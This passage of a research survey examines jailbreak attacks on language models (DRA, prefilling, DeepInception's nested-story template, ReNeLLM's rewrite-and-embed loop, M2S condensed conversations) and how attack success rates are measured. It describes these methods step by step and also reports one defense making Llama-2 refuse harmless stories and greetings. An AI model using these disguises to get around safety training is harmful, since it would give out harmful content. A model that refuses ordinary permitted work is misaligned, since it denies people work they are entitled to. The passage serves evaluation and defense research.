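On Llama-3-70B, the six attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average after ordinary safety training and 8.8% after DeRTa, with almost no loss of helpfulness. This is better evidence for the causal account than anything in the DRA paper, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. DRA was not among the six attacks, but CodeAttack is a fair substitute because it also disguises the request, in its case as a programming task. Its success rate fell from 86.0% to 21.5%. Training only on harmful openings followed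 by refusals did much less against CodeAttack, so a model may need practice refusing at every position in a response to resist a disguised request.

Other researchers test this weakness by prefilling, or writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. The user's request isn't disguised, so disguise can't explain the result, as it could in Liu and colleagues' experiment. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), 100 to 200 tokens of generic harmful text were enough to get past Claude's safeguards. A model can thus continue a harmful answer that it would not have started, even when the request is in plain view. The paper's defense restored refusal in over 95% of cases, which suggests that models keep some ability to refuse even deep into an answer.

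Training helps against prefilling, but unevenly. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a new training method cut the average success rate of prefilling across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama-3-8B stayed above 83%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the start of a harmful reply is inserted into the model's answer after the model has committed to refusing. Training protected Llama substantially and Qwen3 very little, and the protection weakened on both as the inserted text got longer. The paper excludes such insertions from its threat model, in which the attacker controls only the user's messages. DRA gets around that limit by having the model write the text itself.

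At least two other explanations could account for some of DRA's success. One is that models detect harmful text in their answers but don't act on it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two signals inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, one for recognizing harm and one for refusing. Successful PAIR prompts kept the harm signal low while the model read them. Both signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but by then it was too late for the refusal signal to stop it. With CodeAttack, both signals were low during reading and only moderate during writing, so disguising a request may also weaken recognition of harm. Training that linked the two signals, in both the prompt and the answer, cut average attack success by a factor of more than four.

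The other explanation is that models are less reliable at refusing a goal when they have to work it out than when they can read it directly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both refused every harmful goal stated directly in the text, but refused less reliably when they had to assemble the goal from fragments. A DRA prompt also leaves the model to work out the request, even if the model never writes it down. That could explain why DRA still succeeded on more than half the goals on four models after Liu and colleagues removed the reconstruction step.

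## How does DeepInception use nested stories?

DeepInception surrounds a readable request with fiction, whereas DRA scrambles the request so that the target has to rebuild it. DeepInception asks the target to write a story whose characters make up their own stories, and the harmful request becomes a problem those characters are working on. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as a lightweight alternative to attacks that search for a prompt.

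### The template

The attack is a single fixed template with four blanks: the kind of scene (science fiction, for example), the number of characters, the number of layers and the request. The outermost layer is the story the model tells, the next layer is the stories that its characters invent, and so on. Characters at each layer contribute a piece of the answer, and the model collects the pieces at the end of the story. To relax the model's moral concern, Li and colleagues also gave the characters a good cause.

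DeepInception therefore spreads the request over many speakers, none of whom has to give a complete answer. Any harmful content also appears as dialogue in a story, so it looks quite different from a reply to the user.

An attacker only has to fill in the blanks, so DeepInception needs no attacker model, gradients or feedback from the target. It needs only one target call per goal, although more calls help because the target's answers vary. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a success rate on Vicuna of 32% with one answer per goal and 66% with five.

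### The Milgram analogy

Li and colleagues explain the attack by comparing it to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. An experimenter told participants, each playing a teacher, to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and 65% were willing to give potentially dangerous ones. In the team's slides, *Hypnotize Large Language Model to Be Jailbreaker*, the attacker corresponds to the experimenter, the language model to the teacher, and the text it generates to the learner. They emphasize that the experimenter persuaded the teachers gradually instead of issuing direct commands. They think nested instructions also persuade a model gradually, until it reaches a state of "self-loss" in which it follows instructions without considering the danger.

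They also give a probability argument. Let *X* be the plain request and *X′* the story framing added to it. Let *H* be the harmful content and *H′* the story text that the model writes before it. Then:

$$p(H', H \mid X, X') = p(H \mid H', X, X') \cdot p(H' \mid X, X')$$

A well-trained model is very unlikely to produce *H* in response to *X* alone. But it may be likely to write a story, which makes the second factor large. Once the story has begun, harmful content may be a natural continuation, which would make the first factor large too. Li and colleagues call this effect "jointly inducing". Like the hypothesis behind DRA, it depends on text in the model's answer changing what the model writes next.

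The equation itself is just the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model, including one that never gives a harmful answer. The substantive claim is that the first factor is large, and for that Li and colleagues appeal to Milgram. The chance of getting the harmful content also depends on every story the model might write:

$$p(H \mid X, X') = \sum_{H'} p(H \mid H', X, X') \, p(H' \mid X, X')$$

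A model can easily write a long nested story whose characters propose only vague or harmless steps. If most of its likely stories are like this, the sum stays small even if the model readily writes fiction.

Authority is also a poor explanation for the attack. A user has the same authority over the model whether they send the plain request or the template, yet the model refuses the plain request. Something else must explain the difference, most likely that the story disguises what the user wants.

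### What "Harmfulness%" measures

Li and colleagues scored the answers in two ways, and neither gives an ASR in the usual sense. In the first, people rated each answer from 0 (no harmful content) to 5 (severe harm). The paper reports the average rating as a percentage and calls it the jailbreak success rate. A score of 50% could mean that half the answers scored 5 and the rest 0, or that all of them scored near the middle of the scale.

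They chose human raters because they had seen GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, give refusals the top score of 10. A model that a jailbreak can fool, they argued, may be a poor judge of jailbreaks. They nevertheless added a second measure, the Harmfulness Score, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its scale runs from 1 to 5:

- 1 is the ideal response to a request that violates policy.
- 2 is somewhat worse but still within policy.
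- 3 engages with the request without the necessary warnings, but is not glaringly inappropriate.
- 4 includes explicitly prohibited content but doesn't directly do what the user wanted.
- 5 carries out the request completely.

The published percentages fit a simple formula, in which $s_i$ is the judge's score for goal *i* and *n* is the number of goals:

$$\text{Harmfulness\%} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i}{5}$$

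An attack that fails on every goal therefore scores 20%, not zero. In tests, PAIR and another attack called CipherChat both scored exactly 20.0% on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, the score they would get if they had failed on every goal.

A few results are lower than the formula should allow. With 50 goals each scored from 1 to 5, the minimum is 50 of 250 points, or 20%. PAIR scored 18.8% on both Llama-2 and GPT-4, which is 47 points. At least three answers must have counted as zero, perhaps because the judge returned no usable score. The paper also reports 0.0% for plain requests sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after a PAIR attack. That is also below the minimum, and may mean that PAIR had produced no successful attack to follow up.

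### The original results

The main test used 50 AdvBench goals. The table converts each Harmfulness% back to an average score. It also gives the largest share of goals that could have received a 5, assuming the judge scored every answer.

| Target | Harmfulness% | Average score (1 to 5) | Largest possible share of 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 3.56 | 64% |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6% | 3.48 | 62% |
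| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 2.78 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 2.32 | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.8% | 2.14 | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 2.08 | 26% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.6% | 1.98 | 24% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.0% | 1.10 | 2% |

The 41.6% for GPT-4 is an average harmfulness score, not the share of goals on which DeepInception succeeded. The same average could come from 13 fully harmful answers (scored 5) and 37 that were nearly all ideal (scored 1), or from 46 scores of 2 and four of 3, in which case no answer would have contained explicitly prohibited content. Li and colleagues write that the attack is still effective against Claude's safeguards, but the 50 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet together scored only five points above the minimum, so at most one of them can have been a complete success.

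The small sample doesn't seem to have distorted the averages much. On all 520 AdvBench goals, GPT-4 scored 45.5% and Llama-2 scored 38.5%.

Human raters gave lower scores than the GPT-4 judge for every model in the main comparison, including 11.2% for GPT-4 and 36.4% for Llama-2. Part of the gap arises because the judge's lowest possible score is 20%. If the judge's scores are rescaled to run from 0% to 100%, its 41.6% for GPT-4 becomes about 27%, still more than twice the human score, and its score for Llama-2 becomes 28.5%, below the human score. The judge therefore rated the two models almost equally, while the human raters gave Llama-2 more than three times GPT-4's score. Two automatic safety filters marked at least 96.9% of GPT-4's answers to the full set as safe. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that DeepInception evades filters, but the filters would also be expected to give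 this result if most of the answers were harmless.

Fiction makes answers difficult to score. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) identifies role-play text as one kind of irrelevant material that misleads judges, and finds that jailbreaks often fail because they fill the answer with such material, making it unhelpful. Li and colleagues' own follow-up test, on a smaller set of goals, suggests that first answers often lacked detail. GPT-4's human-rated score was 16.0% after the template alone, 36.0% after one further question about the story, and 42.7% after three. The two higher scores come from a multi-turn attack, so they are weak evidence of what a single message can do.

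### What the ablations show

Li and colleagues varied the parts of the template separately. Increasing the number of layers from one to five raised the score, but with too many layers the model's responses sometimes strayed from the original request. Adding characters also helped up to a point, and they chose five or seven characters as a compromise between success and complexity.

How well a scene worked depended on the model. Science fiction and a satirical news discussion worked fairly well on both Falcon and Vicuna, while other scenes worked better on one of the two. Li and colleagues guess that this reflects what each model read during pretraining, but they didn't test that. On both models, combining a change of scene with more layers worked better than either change alone.

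Another experiment compared five prompts, from a plain request to the full template, and collected three answers to each to reduce random variation. The plain request and the request with only a scene did worst. Adding layers helped, and the full template did best.

These results are reasonable evidence that the nested structure matters and that mentioning a fictional setting isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about why, because extra layers and characters also make the task more complicated, lengthen the answer, and give the model more places to put parts of it. Li and colleagues interpret the results as concealment, in which the model focuses on writing a story and overlooks the request inside it. That explanation doesn't depend on the analogy to Milgram's obedience experiments. Falcon and Vicuna were also the two easiest targets in the main test, so different parts of the attack may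 matter most on a model that refuses more.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* found that outright refusals made up a relatively large share of the failures of PAIR, TAP and DeepInception on most models other than Vicuna. The paper takes this as a sign that models can still detect the intent behind these prompts fairly easily.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments tests self-loss more directly. If the template put a model into a lasting state of obedience, the model should also answer plain harmful requests later in the same conversation. After a successful DeepInception attack, the researchers sent two new requests with no story around them. By human rating, Falcon's score rose from 37.6% to 66.8%, compared with 20.5% when the same test followed PAIR. Vicuna's score fell from 48.8% to 22.8%, and the scores for Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell to zero. The GPT-4 judge scored those three models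 between 27% and 32%, not far above the judge's minimum of 20%.

Falcon behaved roughly as the analogy predicts. The three models that refused more reliably did not. Their behavior fits much better with the idea that the story disguised the requests, because they refused them again once the story was gone.

### Two defenses

The researchers tested two defenses that only add text to the target's input. Self-reminder adds a system message telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. In-context defense inserts an example exchange in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. The table gives the average human ratings, where 0% means complete failure.

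| Target | No added defense | Self-reminder | In-context defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 48.8% | 41.2% | 31.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 37.6% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.2% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | 11.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Either defense nearly eliminated the attack on Llama-2 and the two GPT models, but Vicuna remained vulnerable under both. A short reminder can only help a model that has already learned to recognize and refuse harmful requests, which may be why it helped Vicuna so little. The large drop in attack success on Llama-2 also fits the strong effect its system prompt had on DRA.

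In-context defense made Llama-2 refuse some harmless requests. Li and colleagues show the defended model refusing to write an ordinary science fiction story, refusing a version of the template with no harmful request in it, and answering a greeting with a warning about illegal acts. These individual examples don't measure how often the model refused harmless requests, but they suggest that the defense stopped DeepInception on Llama-2 partly by making the model refuse to write fiction at all.

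## What are multi-stage prompts, and are they still single-turn?

Papers use "multi-stage" for three different things:

- An attacker prepares a prompt in several steps, such as rewriting a request and then disguising it, and sends only the finished prompt.
- One message gives the model several tasks to do in order.
- The attacker holds a real conversation, in which later messages build on earlier answers.

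An attack is single-turn if the target receives only one message, even if that message took several steps to write or contains several tasks. An attack that unfolds over a conversation, such as Crescendo, is multi-turn. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), which introduced Crescendo, notes that a system without a history feature may resist it better.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a goal across separate conversations and combine the answers afterward. Each conversation can be a single message, but the attack doesn't meet the definition of a single-turn jailbreak because no single prompt produces the whole harmful answer.

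### How ReNeLLM prepares a prompt

ReNeLLM does its work before the target receives anything. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, combined two kinds of disguise, rewording the request and placing it inside an ordinary task. The method runs as a loop:

1. The attacker model, GPT-3.5, rewrites the goal using between one and six kinds of edit in a random order. The edits change the wording, spelling or language but should keep the meaning.
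2. GPT-3.5 checks whether the new version still asks for something harmful. If it doesn't, ReNeLLM discards it and starts again from the original goal.
3. ReNeLLM puts the request into one of three tasks, chosen at random: completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text.
4. The target answers and GPT-3.5 judges the answer. After a failure, the loop starts again, for up to 20 rounds.

The check in step 2 does a similar job to TAP's off-topic pruning. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR* that it can use many attacker calls, which a count of target calls leaves out. Unlike PAIR, ReNeLLM doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, so each round is a new random draw.

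Ding and colleagues ran this search against Claude 2 on all 520 AdvBench goals, then transferred the resulting prompts to other models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The success rate on GPT-4 was 58.9%, compared with 33.3% for PAIR in the same test. GPT-4 answered each transferred prompt once, but the search could already have called Claude 2 up to 20 times to produce it.

With six prompts per goal, at least one worked on GPT-4 for 96.0% of goals. Six unrelated attempts with a 58.9% chance each would do even better:

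$$1 - (1 - 0.589)^6 \approx 99.5\%$$

So the jump to 96.0% needs no explanation beyond the extra tries.

The ablation used two of the six edits and the code task. Where the researchers tested more than one version, the table gives the higher rate.

| Target | Plain request | Rewriting only | Code task only | Code task and rewriting | Full ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 95.4% | 92.7% | 86.9% |
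| GPT-4 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 11.4% | 26.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 22.7% | 51.2% |

Rewriting alone had almost no effect. The code task alone was enough for GPT-3.5, and adding rewriting slightly lowered the success rate there, perhaps because it made some requests harder to understand. On the other three models, the attack needed both. The last column is harder to interpret because the full method adds four more edits, two more tasks and a search that keeps prompts that worked on Claude 2. Some of its advantage, especially on Claude 2, must come from that selection.

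### How M2S condenses a conversation

M2S (Multi-turn-to-Single-turn) combines all of the user's messages from a finished multi-turn attack into one message. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three formats for doing this with fixed rules, two that look like lists and one that looks like code. The target model answers the items in order within one reply. M2S needs no attacker model, although someone has to write the original conversation.

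The main test used the Multi-turn Human Jailbreak dataset, which contains 537 successful conversations from professional red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses. Ha and colleagues replayed the conversations on four models and compared the results with those of the condensed versions. GPT-4o, also one of the targets, judged the answers using StrongREJECT, a rubric that scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how much it would help with the harmful goal. The researchers counted a score of 0.25 or more as a success because that threshold best matched the labels of two human experts.

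The table also shows how often an answer received a perfect 1.0.

| Target | ASR: original conversation | ASR: single formats | ASR: best of three formats | Perfect scores: original | Perfect scores: single formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% | 39.3% | 33.0–44.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% | 31.7% | 15.6–22.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% | 16.0% | 10.1–11.2% |
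| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% | 13.6% | 12.1–13.8% |

The paper's main result is that M2S beats the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure is for GPT-4o and compares the best of three M2S answers with a single scored answer from the conversation. Compared individually, the condensed formats did better than the conversations in six of the twelve pairings and worse in the other six, with an average gain of about 1.8 points.

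They also produced fewer perfect scores in ten of the twelve pairings. On GPT-4o-mini, the code-like format matched the conversation's ASR almost exactly, but 22.9% of its scores were perfect, compared with 31.7% for the conversation. Condensing a conversation therefore seems to preserve its chance of getting some harmful content better than its chance of getting a complete answer. Much of that difference isn't visible in the ASR at a threshold of 0.25. A follow-up, *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025), raised the threshold to 0.70 so that scores wouldn't reach the ceiling too early.

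The code-like format did better on two other sets of multi-turn attacks, CoSafe and ATTACK_600. In both sets, its ASR was 3.4 to 12.3 points higher than the original conversation's on all four models.

### Do the turns themselves matter?

The M2S results are good evidence that many attacks written as conversations don't need separate messages. They don't rule out that conversation helps an attacker, because the user's side of each replayed conversation was fixed, while a live attacker could have changed course when a new target refused. The scoring may also have favored M2S, since the judge read only the last answer of each conversation but the whole reply to each condensed prompt.

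Ha and colleagues suggest that some tactics, such as telling the model to continue after a refusal, depend on having multiple turns, but their counts offer little support for this. Of 18 conversations that used this tactic, one fell from a high score to zero when condensed into a single prompt, two rose from zero to a high score, and ten scored high both ways.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They disguised AdvBench goals with a word-substitution cipher and sent the same content either as one message or split across several. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labeled the answers by hand. The success rates were close, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several.

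But the two versions often succeeded on different goals. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of successful attacks worked only as a single message and none worked only as a conversation. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between answers, but that wouldn't easily explain why the conversation did better on one model and the single message did better on the other. A test that uses only one form can miss a real weakness even if the average success rates are similar.

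Imitating a conversation within a prompt may contribute as much to an attack's success as holding a real one. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) describes an attack that splits a harmful question into pieces. The attack worked less well when all the pieces arrived in one message, though its success rate remained fairly high on GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. Adding an imitation of the earlier exchange to that message improved the results, with a success rate of 91.2% on GPT-4o-mini. This version is still single-turn because the target model never wrote the answers that the message attributes to it.

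Other experiments suggest that real conversations work better. In *MultiBreak*, extending the same harmful intents to six turns raised success by up to 44.8 percentage points in the categories where single-turn prompts did worst. However, a separate attack model wrote the single-turn prompts, so the comparison also reflects how good that model was. *SoK* tested whether multi-turn attacks succeed only because they use more text and more queries. When those quantities were matched, success depended more on how the attack organized its intent across the conversation. This is broadly consistent with the M2S results, because a condensed prompt keeps the order of the original messages and loses only the breaks between them.

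### Why might splitting a request weaken refusal?

One explanation is that the prompt conceals the harmful request, as DeepInception's stories do. Another is that the model recognizes the harmful request but prioritizes the ordinary task. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation for ReNeLLM. They measured how much weight a model gave each word in a few example prompts, and found that the weight moved from the harmful request toward the surrounding task. This is weak evidence, because a longer prompt spreads the weight over more words.

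Two of their other experiments are more informative. When used as filters, GPT-4 caught about 89% of ReNeLLM's prompts and GPT-3.5 about 18%. GPT-4 could therefore recognize most of these requests as harmful when asked to check, even though it often answered such prompts.

The researchers also tried different system prompts. When the system prompt told the model to be safe and useful, ReNeLLM's success rate on GPT-4 was 48.4%. Adding an instruction to prioritize safety cut the rate to 4.9% on GPT-4 but left it at 82.1% on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's rate fell to 3.3% only when the system prompt also told it to examine the request for harmful content before answering. The attack seems to succeed on GPT-4 mostly because the model doesn't prioritize safety, and on GPT-3.5 mostly because the model doesn't recognize the concealed harmful request.

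Training against one disguise may not help with another. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to refuse harmful requests inside the code task. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero with the table task, which has a similar structure, but was still 88.1% with the text-continuation task.

For M2S, Ha and colleagues propose "contextual blindness", meaning that a list or code structure hides the harmful sequence from safeguards. They didn't test this inside a model, and their results with Llama Guard 3 suggest the opposite. The filter let through 66.1% of the original conversations but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the condensed prompts in any one format. The M2S rate exceeded that of the original conversations, at 71.0%, only when an attacker could try all three formats. *Defensive M2S* (2026) uses condensed conversations to train filters, which caught 98.0% of the attacks in a small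 multi-turn test set.

Real conversations may have an additional effect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a model's internal state during Crescendo attacks. The state was more like those produced by harmless text when the model had the full conversation in context than when it had only the last message. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for why the model complies. They didn't change the internal state to test whether the model would then refuse, so the shift could be a side effect of a long, mostly innocent conversation rather than a cause of compliance.

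### What counts as one attempt?

He and colleagues count every answer that the target generates as one target call. Under that rule, the three meanings of "multi-stage" have different costs:

| Meaning | Example | Target calls for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation in several steps | ReNeLLM | One for the finished prompt, plus any made while searching for it |
| Several tasks in one message | M2S | One for each format tried |
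| Real conversation | Crescendo | One for each turn, plus any retries |

To compare PAIR with multi-turn attacks, *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives PAIR five attempts and each conversation up to five turns. This makes the number of target calls roughly equal, but PAIR gets five separate chances to produce a complete jailbreak, while a conversation may use most of its calls for preparation. A multi-turn limit can also be misleading, because the attack may succeed before it uses a second turn. The attack in *PsychJail* (2026) allows up to five turns, but on all four targets the median success came on the first turn, when the attack was still single-turn.

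The same problem affects M2S. Its best-of-three rate gives the judge three answers to score, one for each condensed format, while replaying an original conversation gives it only one. Comparing the number of target calls hides this difference and makes the best-of-three rate look fair or even strict, because trying all three formats takes three calls, while replaying a conversation takes about 5.4 on average (2,912 user messages across 537 conversations).

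## What exactly does an attack success rate count?

Researchers use "ASR" for M2S's best-of-three score, PAIR's score after up to 90 target calls, and the score of an attack that gets one answer per goal. All of these are percentages of goals, but the conditions for counting a goal as a success differ.

### Goals, not attempts

Some of the confusion about attack success rate (ASR) comes from its name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR is the share of goals on which the attacker succeeds, although it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to each of 50 goals, and 25 of the goals get exactly one harmful answer. The ASR is 50%, but only 25 of the 5,000 answers, or 0.5%, are harmful.

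Published definitions don't always make clear what an attack success rate (ASR) counts. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models and defined the ASR as successful queries divided by total queries. For one attack, though, they collected 50 answers per question and counted the question as a success if any of them passed.

### One-shot, best-of-K and every-time rates

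Take a test with *n* goals. Let $y_{i,t}$ be the target's answer on try *t* at goal $G_i$, and let *J* be 1 if the judge marks that answer as a success and 0 if it doesn't. The one-shot rate gives each goal a single answer:

$$\text{One-shot} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(G_i, y_{i,1})$$

The best-of-K rate counts a goal if any of up to *K* answers passes:

$$\text{Best-of-}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{t \le K} J(G_i, y_{i,t})$$

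A much stricter rate, which could be called the every-time rate, counts a goal only if all of *k* answers pass:

$$\text{Every-time} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{t=1}^{k} J(G_i, y_{i,t})$$

The rate that matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who can read every answer and keep the best one needs only a single success, but one who posts a prompt online for others to use wants it to work nearly every time.

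If the tries at goal *i* are independent and each succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected one-shot rate is the average of $p_i$, the expected best-of-K rate is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^K$, and the expected every-time rate is the average of $p_i^k$. The one-shot rate therefore doesn't determine the other two.

Imagine two models that both have a one-shot rate of 10%. On the first, every goal succeeds with probability 0.1. On the second, a tenth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do. With 20 independent tries per goal, the first model's rate becomes

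$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 88\%$$

while the second model's rate stays at 10%. These are the two extremes. For a one-shot rate of 10%, any other mix of easy and hard goals gives a best-of-20 rate somewhere in between.

Real models do fall in between. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models, with no attack, and collected 20 answers to each at several temperatures. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unstable requests were concentrated in areas where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Answers to 89% of the copyright requests varied substantially, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

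Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a Beta distribution to describe such mixtures in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. This distribution covers values from 0 to 1, and two parameters, α and β, set its shape. The average success probability is α/(α + β). For common attacks, the researchers usually found α below 1, which means that many goals have a success probability close to zero. The middle row of the table below uses α = 0.4 and β = 3.6, which again give an average of 10%.

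| How success probability varies across goals | One-shot | Best of 20 | All 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds with probability 0.1 | 10% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4 and β = 3.6 | 10% | 54% | 1.1% |
| A tenth of goals always succeed, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The tries can use different prompts. A researcher can test several versions of an attack and count a goal as achieved if any version works, or report only the version with the highest rate over all goals. Maple and colleagues found that different PAIR settings succeeded on different goals, and that the same was true of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a cipher. Across 36 bijection learning settings on Mistral-7B, the average success rate was 15.9% and the highest was 81%, but every goal had at least one setting that worked.

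Papers don't name these quantities consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" when each goal can have its own winning prompt, while the paper on the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the single best template across all goals. Chouldechova and colleagues also separate rates measured on the goals used to tune the attack from rates on new goals. Choosing the best template and scoring it on the same goals overstates how well it works, which is one reason HarmBench prohibits tuning on its test set.

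### When a prompt must work more than once

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose an every-time rate called Consistency for Attack Success as a standard measure. Their test procedure, CAS-eval, counts a jailbreak prompt as a success only if it gets a harmful verdict on all *k* evaluations. They applied it to PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N (an attack that makes small random changes to a request until one version works), with five open-weight models as targets and versions of Llama Guard as judges.

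The paper's summary reports drops of up to 30 percentage points when a prompt must succeed more than once, but the drops in the detailed results are a little smaller. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks didn't change, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

Most of this inconsistency came from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it gave the same verdict each time it read the same answer, the drop disappeared in every configuration, as expected if the procedure was mostly rejudging answers instead of collecting new ones. The result is good evidence that a single verdict from a randomized judge can overstate an ASR, but much weaker evidence about whether the target would give a harmful answer ten times in a row. To test that, a researcher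 would have to draw ten fresh answers and judge them consistently.

### What makes two rates comparable?

In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, an ASR is an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a population. To say what that quantity is, a researcher has to specify a threat model with three parts:

- **The success criterion** says which answers count as undesirable.
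- **The distribution of goals** is the wider population of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent.
- **The conditions of attack** cover the attacker's access, resources and information, including whether the prompts came from attacking this model or a different one.

The researcher also needs a rule for combining several tries at a goal. With a single try, the underlying quantity is

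$$\alpha = \Pr_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = 1\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of goals, *P* is the prompt that the attack produces for goal *G*, and *s* is the success criterion. An actual test can only approximate this. A judge takes the place of *s*, and a list of goals such as AdvBench takes the place of $\mathcal{D}$.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two ASRs is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for patients on the standard one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which drug is better.

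The second requirement, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its underlying quantity. An ASR can be inaccurate if the list of goals is unrepresentative, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

A useful ASR requires a good criterion as well as an accurate judge. If a researcher defined an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply that rule without error, but the resulting ASR would have nothing to do with safety.

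The framework applies to ASRs that researchers use as measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one harmful answer is enough to show that a model can produce it.

### 392 answers against one

Their main case is a comparison from the 2023 paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, such as temperature, that control how the model picks its next token. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the paper reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

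Generation Exploitation generated far more answers per goal than GCG did. It used 49 decoding settings and drew eight answers under each, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge decided whether it was a jailbreak. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps of optimization and then generated one answer with the final string. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 31% is based on a single answer per goal.

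With 392 tries, even a very unlikely success becomes almost certain. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 98\%$$

So the comparison fails the requirement of conceptual coherence and can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would generate answers with 392 of the strings GCG produced while running, and count the attack as successful on a goal if any of them worked. Both attacks would then have the same number of answers, though not the same amount of computation.

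They then checked whether the decoding settings mattered. They drew 49 answers to each of the original paper's 100 harmful requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

The explanation is the same as in the two-model example. Raising the temperature made success less likely on many requests, but increased its probability from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. The average barely changed, but more requests could succeed at least once in 49 tries. Much of the apparent effect of unusual settings therefore came from combining random answers with a generous counting rule. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings may have had some effect of their own there.

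### Repeating the plain request

If many tries can produce a high ASR by themselves, an attack that gets many tries should have to beat the plain request given the same number of tries. Most papers try the plain request only once. Chu and colleagues also tried it once in their comparison, while allowing attacks that revise their prompts up to 50 changes per question.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 questions from that study unmodified to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same questions with one answer each, and 88% for LAA, the strongest of their 17 attacks. Most of the other attacks scored below 60% on this model.

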